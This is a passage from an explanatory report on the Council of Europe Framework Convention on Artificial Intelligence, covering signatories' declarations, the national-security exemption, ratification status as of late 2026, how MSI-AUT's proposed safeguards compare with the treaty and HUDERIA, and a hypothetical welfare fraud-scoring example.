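Article 3 partly addresses this objection by barring a party from using its choice to limit its existing international human rights obligations. For European states, these include a duty to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, which Yeung had emphasised in her study for MSI-AUT. The safeguard offers less protection in countries outside the European Convention, where the treaty might have added most. Stoyanova also argues that general wording does not in itself make the treaty's obligations weak, because states must interpret them consistently with human rights law. But she still concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection.

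Three signatories have declared their choice, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Approach to private actors | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI | Not specified |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures" | Not specified |
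| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI | The AI Act, with other EU law contributing |

Norway did what the Assembly's committee had asked for, without qualification. Ukraine chose the other option and did not indicate what measures it would take. The EU made the same basic choice as Norway but tied it to existing EU legislation. The Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, specified in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Companies in the EU are therefore unlikely to face new duties from the treaty itself.

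The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to decide. Once the treaty binds them, they will have two years to report to the other parties on what they have done about public authorities and companies. Those reports may be the first real test of what "other appropriate measures" means.

### Security, defence and research

Article 3 answers the national security question that CAHAI left open. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, a term the article does not define. The treaty does not cover national defence.

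Activities covered by the security exemption must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. But an intelligence service can use an AI system without the risk assessments, documentation and independent oversight that the treaty would otherwise require. Human rights law will often be hard to enforce, since people seldom learn that a security service has used AI against them. Respondents to the consultation had ranked security uses of AI among the areas of greatest risk, so the exemption is a serious gap.

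The EU's governments had little reason to object. Their AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. In their 2026 decision, they also told the Commission not to discuss security-related AI in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. The treaty leaves any party free to apply it to national security activities, although the Council of the European Union describes them as "excluded from the scope".

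The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. CAHAI had wanted negotiators to consider banning even research into systems that posed an unacceptable risk.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Nine states and the EU signed the treaty in Vilnius: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Montenegro signed that November. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed in 2025. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 21 signatories.

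Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU's governments approved ratification on 21 April, and the EU deposited its ratification on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's "first Party". Overheid.nl listed no other ratification on 23 October 2026, and none appears to have followed by early December.

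The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts only towards the total of five. Four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states.

Those three member states are harder to find because the EU's governments concluded that only the EU had the power to join. None of its 27 countries has therefore signed separately, although all of them belong to the Council of Europe. That leaves 19 member states, 15 of which have signed, including Switzerland. A conference in Zurich in September 2026 discussed Switzerland's path to ratification. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty's waiting period of at least three months would delay its start until 1 April 2027.

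EU countries might still join in their own right, but too late to count toward this threshold. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If it doesn't get them, the Commission is to propose letting the 27 join alongside it. The parties will settle the voting rules by consensus, so any one of them could block the EU's request. They will do this after the treaty enters into force, within a year.

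The delay also limits the treaty's global reach. Only member states, the EU and the non-members that helped draft the treaty can sign now. Other countries must wait until it is in force and then need an invitation approved by all the parties. This probably applies to Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, which became observers in the CAI but are not among the 11 non-members listed in the explanatory report.

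Some websites misreport the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claimed that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova have only signed it, and France has not signed in its own name. The United States has also only signed the treaty, though other sites report that the US Senate ratified it.

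## Which of MSI-AUT's ideas survived in the treaty?

Most of the safeguards that MSI-AUT proposed have some counterpart in the Framework Convention. The negotiators usually kept a safeguard's aim but left out the instructions for achieving it. They drew on another source to decide which software the treaty should cover.

### What the negotiators acknowledged

The preamble of the Framework Convention mentions neither the 2019 Declaration nor the 2020 Recommendation. This proves little about their influence, because the negotiators cited almost only treaties there, including Convention 108. They also left out the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), even though they used the OECD's definition of AI.

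The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the documents that the treaty's negotiators took into account, including both MSI-AUT texts. The list also includes the OECD principles, the Parliamentary Assembly's resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act.

Being on this list shows that the negotiators knew a text, but not what they took from it. Elsewhere in the report, they credited the OECD for the definition of AI, the Council of Europe's Statute for the wording on defence, and a 1984 recommendation for the meaning of "public authority". They cited neither MSI-AUT text in their commentary on the definition, principles, remedies and risk provisions. The only evidence that any single idea came from MSI-AUT is therefore similarity, which a common source can often explain.

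| Idea | MSI-AUT's texts | CAHAI's feasibility study | Treaty | Link to MSI-AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Algorithmic systems, including fixed-rule software | The same definition | AI systems that infer how to produce outputs (Article 2) | None: the definition is the OECD's |
| Lifecycle | From the proposal stage onward | Entire lifecycle | All activities from design to retirement | Similar, but the OECD is the named source |
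| Impact assessment | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with independent review | A uniform model for assessments | Risk and impact management (Article 16) | Similar; CAHAI cited the Recommendation, but Convention 108+ is a possible common source |
| Notice | People learn when a system makes or aids a significant decision | Notice of AI decisions and of interaction with AI | Notice of interaction with AI, as appropriate (Article 15) | Weak; data protection guidelines are closer |
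| Contesting decisions | A hearing, a review and a non-automated decision | Review by a person | Information for contesting decisions, and a complaints procedure (Article 14) | Similar; Convention 108+ overlaps |
| Remedies | Judicial and non-judicial, for public and private violations | Information needed for an effective remedy | Accessible and effective remedies, where existing obligations require them (Article 14) | Common source: human rights treaties |
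| Refusing systems | No use by public authorities where significant risks remain | Precaution, including possible prohibitions | Duty to assess the need for bans (Article 16) | Similar aim; CAHAI's proposals are closer |
| Manipulation | Legal guarantees against it | Right to be excluded from AI-enabled manipulation | Protection of autonomy and free opinion (Articles 5 and 7) | Similar wording, with CAHAI in between |

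### From algorithmic systems to AI systems

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The negotiators took this from the OECD's definition, as revised on 8 November 2023, so that states could apply several international texts with one vocabulary. According to the Council of Europe, the definition distinguishes AI from simpler software that only executes rules written by people.

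MSI-AUT had deliberately included that simpler software, and CAHAI had followed it. In the feasibility study, the Council of Europe recorded a consensus that a future framework should be technology-neutral and cover automated decision-making in general. The treaty is narrower. It does not apply when an agency's software wrongly stops people's benefits because somebody wrote a bad rule, even though the harm is the same as if a learning system had made the mistake.

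The negotiators could have kept the wider definition without regulating spam filters, since the treaty covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States can still cover the systems that the narrower definition leaves out, because Article 1 allows measures that apply regardless of the technology and Article 22 allows wider protection than the treaty requires.

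The idea of covering an AI system's whole lifecycle fared better. MSI-AUT wanted governments to examine a system from "the proposal stage" onward, and the treaty refers to "activities within the lifecycle" almost throughout. But the negotiators credited the OECD for their examples of lifecycle stages, which run from planning and design to retirement. The OECD had defined the lifecycle in the principles it adopted in May 2019, months before MSI-AUT finished. PACE later also asked for a treaty covering "the whole life cycle". The idea was common by then, and nothing shows that the negotiators took it from MSI-AUT.

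### Assessing risks and refusing systems

Under MSI-AUT's guidelines on impact assessment in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020), a public authority should assess a system before buying it, during development, at regular milestones and throughout its use. Trade secrets should not prevent these assessments. Independent experts should review every assessment of a high-risk system, and the public should have access to assessments that states carry out or commission.

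Article 16 keeps MSI-AUT's idea that assessment should be repeated. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle, with monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, the measures must include testing before first use and take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. MSI-AUT's draft had a high-risk threshold, which the data protection committee criticised, and Article 16 has none. In practice the difference may be small, because the measures can vary with the severity and probability of harm. The explanatory report also allows states to require assessments only for predefined categories of system, or to do part of the work by classifying risks in regulation.

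Independent review and publication did not survive as duties. The Council of Europe mentions both only as possibilities. Documentation "may include public reporting of adverse impacts", and testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Article 26 does require each state to have independent and impartial oversight with enough powers, expertise and resources, and MSI-AUT had also asked for well-resourced supervisory institutions. But an oversight body can monitor compliance with the treaty without checking a particular agency's assessment.

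The two texts differ more on what should happen when an assessment finds serious risks. Under the Recommendation, a public authority should not use a system if the assessment finds significant human rights risks that the authority cannot mitigate. If the system is already running, the authority should stop using it at least until it has dealt with the risk. The Council of Europe also asked governments to require that systems be refused if they carry a high risk of irreversible damage or are too opaque for people to control.

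Article 16(4) obliges states only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures", and only for uses that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that finds no such use need not consider a ban. The clause also concerns types of use, such as social scoring, whereas MSI-AUT's rule would stop an individual system. The explanatory report advises states to look first for ways to mitigate the risk and to allow for lifting a ban later, which closely follows CAHAI's final paper. The clause therefore more likely came from CAHAI than from MSI-AUT.

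### Notice, contesting decisions and remedies

MSI-AUT wanted people to know, from their first contact, when an algorithmic system makes or aids a decision that may significantly affect their rights. Its guideline also covers "selection processes", such as choosing whom to inspect. CAHAI proposed a similar right, and also a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system rather than a person.

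Only CAHAI's second right became a specific duty to notify people. Under Article 15(2), states must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system know it is not human. The Council of Europe gives the example of chatbots on government websites. The duty does little for someone whose file a system scores in the background, since that person never interacts with it. It also appears to have come from outside MSI-AUT, because in the feasibility study the Council of Europe supported the second right by citing the data protection committee's guidelines on AI.

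People affected by background decisions must rely on Article 14. It requires states to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights reaches authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", the people affected. The information must be sufficient to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". In this respect the treaty improves on Convention 108+, which is limited to "solely" automated decisions. MSI-AUT had also covered decisions that a system "aided", and CAHAI those that it "informed", so this is one of the more plausible examples of an idea passing from MSI-AUT into the treaty. The negotiators weakened it by letting each state define "substantially informed".

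Article 14 even provides, where relevant and appropriate, for contesting the use of the system itself. MSI-AUT had asked companies to offer remedies to people who wanted to contest the introduction or continued use of a system. The resemblance is close, but no document establishes a connection.

The non-automated alternative survived less well. Under the 2020 Recommendation, contesting a decision should include an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of obtaining "a non-automated decision", and people should not be able to waive this right. Article 15(1) of the treaty provides only for effective safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". The explanatory report suggests review, before or after the decision, by people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which would help to prevent rubber-stamping. But reviewing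 a machine's decision is not the same as deciding the case without a machine, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Both texts restate older law on remedies. MSI-AUT relied on the European Convention, and the treaty's negotiators used terms from that convention, the UN's covenant on civil and political rights and the American Convention on Human Rights. The treaty requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's international obligations already do. MSI-AUT had gone further by asking for affordable procedures for violations by both public and private actors. It also asked for public records of how many people contested a system and what happened next, which have no equivalent in the treaty.

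### Manipulation and autonomy

The 2019 Declaration's central concern was people's capacity to think and decide independently, which the treaty protects in two articles. Article 7 requires respect for individual autonomy, and Article 5 requires states to seek to protect people's "ability to freely form opinions" as part of protecting democratic processes.

The treaty's principles and obligations do not mention manipulation, but its explanatory report does. The drafters thought a reference to autonomy particularly appropriate because of AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation". They also wrote that democracy depends on people's capacity to form an opinion and act on it, which is very close to the Declaration's argument. This is the strongest case for the Declaration's influence, because the drafters listed it among the texts they had taken into account. However, CAHAI had also made autonomy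 one of its nine principles, so the idea could have come through CAHAI's study alone.

The drafters did not adopt the Declaration's attempt to define when persuasion becomes unacceptable. Their examples of protective measures are cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against false information. Neither would necessarily stop a shop or a political campaign from using accurate information to exploit a person's weaknesses.

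### Whistle-blowers and trade secrets

MSI-AUT asked states to protect employees who warn regulators or the public that a system fails to respect human rights, or may fail to do so in future. CAHAI also wanted such protection. The treaty has no article on it. The explanatory report describes protection for "internal whistleblowers" as "one option, in some cases", and refers to a general 2014 recommendation on whistle-blowers.

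The negotiators also protected commercial secrecy more than MSI-AUT had. Under MSI-AUT's guidelines, intellectual property and trade secrets should not prevent transparency about systems that states use or buy. The explanatory report instead treats trade secrets as one of several interests that states must balance against transparency. A company that refuses to disclose how its product works could more easily defend itself under the treaty than under the guidelines.

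### Is the treaty too general?

These omissions support the objection that the treaty is too general to change much, as does Stoyanova's conclusion that the negotiators lowered the level of protection. Most obligations require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can point to laws it already has. The Council of Europe confirms in the explanatory report that existing measures may suffice and that the treaty creates no new human rights.

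The drafters replied that the generality was intentional. The principles had to work across different legal traditions and many uses of AI, and remain useful as the technology changed. They also argued that states are best placed to choose regulation that suits their own circumstances. They expected further instruments to supplement the treaty, and the Conference of the Parties can consider adding to it.

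This is a good reason to leave methods open, but a less convincing reason to omit results. A duty to publish assessments of public systems, for example, would still let each country decide who carries them out and how. Convention 108+ is also open to countries worldwide, yet it gives individuals a specific right concerning automated decisions. The missing detail probably reflects what governments were willing to accept as well as the differences between their legal systems.

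### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has put some of the detail into a separate method, called HUDERIA, for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. CAHAI's Policy Development Group commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), the CAI's secretariat traced the work to recommendations in CAHAI's final paper. The CAI adopted the general methodology in November 2024. The Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025 and the first set of supporting tools a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*.

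The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides an assessment into four parts:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system's purpose and setting, looks for risk factors and maps who might suffer harm. It then decides whether the risk justifies further work, or whether to abandon the system.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies affected groups, considers which viewpoints it lacks itself and decides how to involve people.
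3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, the team estimates how serious it is, how many people it would reach and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team tries to avoid harm first, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and compensates them only as a last resort.

The team repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change. In the first part, the team also answers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", including whether existing methods would solve the problem better than AI. These questions bring back much of MSI-AUT's concern with whether to build or buy a system at all. HUDERIA supplies the assessment method that MSI-AUT's guidelines lacked.

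HUDERIA restores less of what the treaty lost. The Council of Europe suggests that teams publish their findings "where appropriate" and consider bringing in outside experts, though this is not the same as independent review. The methodology calls for teams to note the degree of human intervention in a system, but not to offer a non-automated alternative, and it does not provide for whistle-blowers. It is voluntary, sets no minimum standards and is not meant as an aid to interpreting the treaty. The 2020 Recommendation is also non-binding, but it remains the firmer guide on review and publication.

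HUDERIA also shows little direct influence from MSI-AUT. Its "socio-technical" approach matches the passage in CAHAI's feasibility study that refers readers to the Recommendation. Its terms for measuring harm come from established human rights practice, including the UN Guiding Principles.

### A welfare agency buys a fraud-scoring system

Suppose a public welfare agency buys a private company's system for scoring benefit claimants by their risk of fraud. Investigators examine the people with the highest scores and can suspend their payments.

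The Recommendation applies however the system works. The treaty applies if the system learned from past cases how to calculate a score, but probably not if programmers wrote a list of warning signs and the points for each. If the system did learn from past cases, the purchase falls under the full treaty, because the Council of Europe expressly counts public procurement and contracts as acting on an authority's behalf.

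Under the Recommendation, the system is high risk, since claimants cannot opt out without losing support they may depend on. Before signing the contract, the agency should assess the effect on human rights, check whether the data act as a proxy for characteristics such as ethnicity, and compare the system with alternatives. Independent experts should review the assessment, and the agency should publish it. If the system flags one ethnic group unfairly and nobody can correct this, the agency should not use it.

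Under the treaty, the state must ensure that somebody identifies and reduces the same risks, and that documentation exists. It can choose whether to require outside review and publication. If the bias persists, the state must ensure that the harm is "adequately addressed", which does not necessarily mean abandoning the system.

Suppose the system flags a claimant. Under the Recommendation, she should know from the start that software helps select people for investigation. The treaty's duty to disclose interaction with AI doesn't help her, because she has only filled in a form. She may be entitled to information under Article 14, but the state decides when telling her is appropriate and may make exceptions for important public interests.

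If the agency stops her payments, the treaty requires that she be able to complain to a competent authority. Whether she must also receive enough information to contest the decision depends on how far the score influenced it. The agency might argue that the score only prompted an investigation and an official then decided on other evidence. This argument would fail under the Recommendation, because selecting her for investigation itself counts. The Recommendation also calls for a hearing and a decision made without the system. It says that a company employee who knew about the bias and warned the public should be protected, but the treaty leaves that to national law.

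As of December 2026, the claimant could not enforce either text in court. In an EU country, she would have to rely on EU law even after the treaty takes effect, because of how the Council of the European Union chose to implement it.
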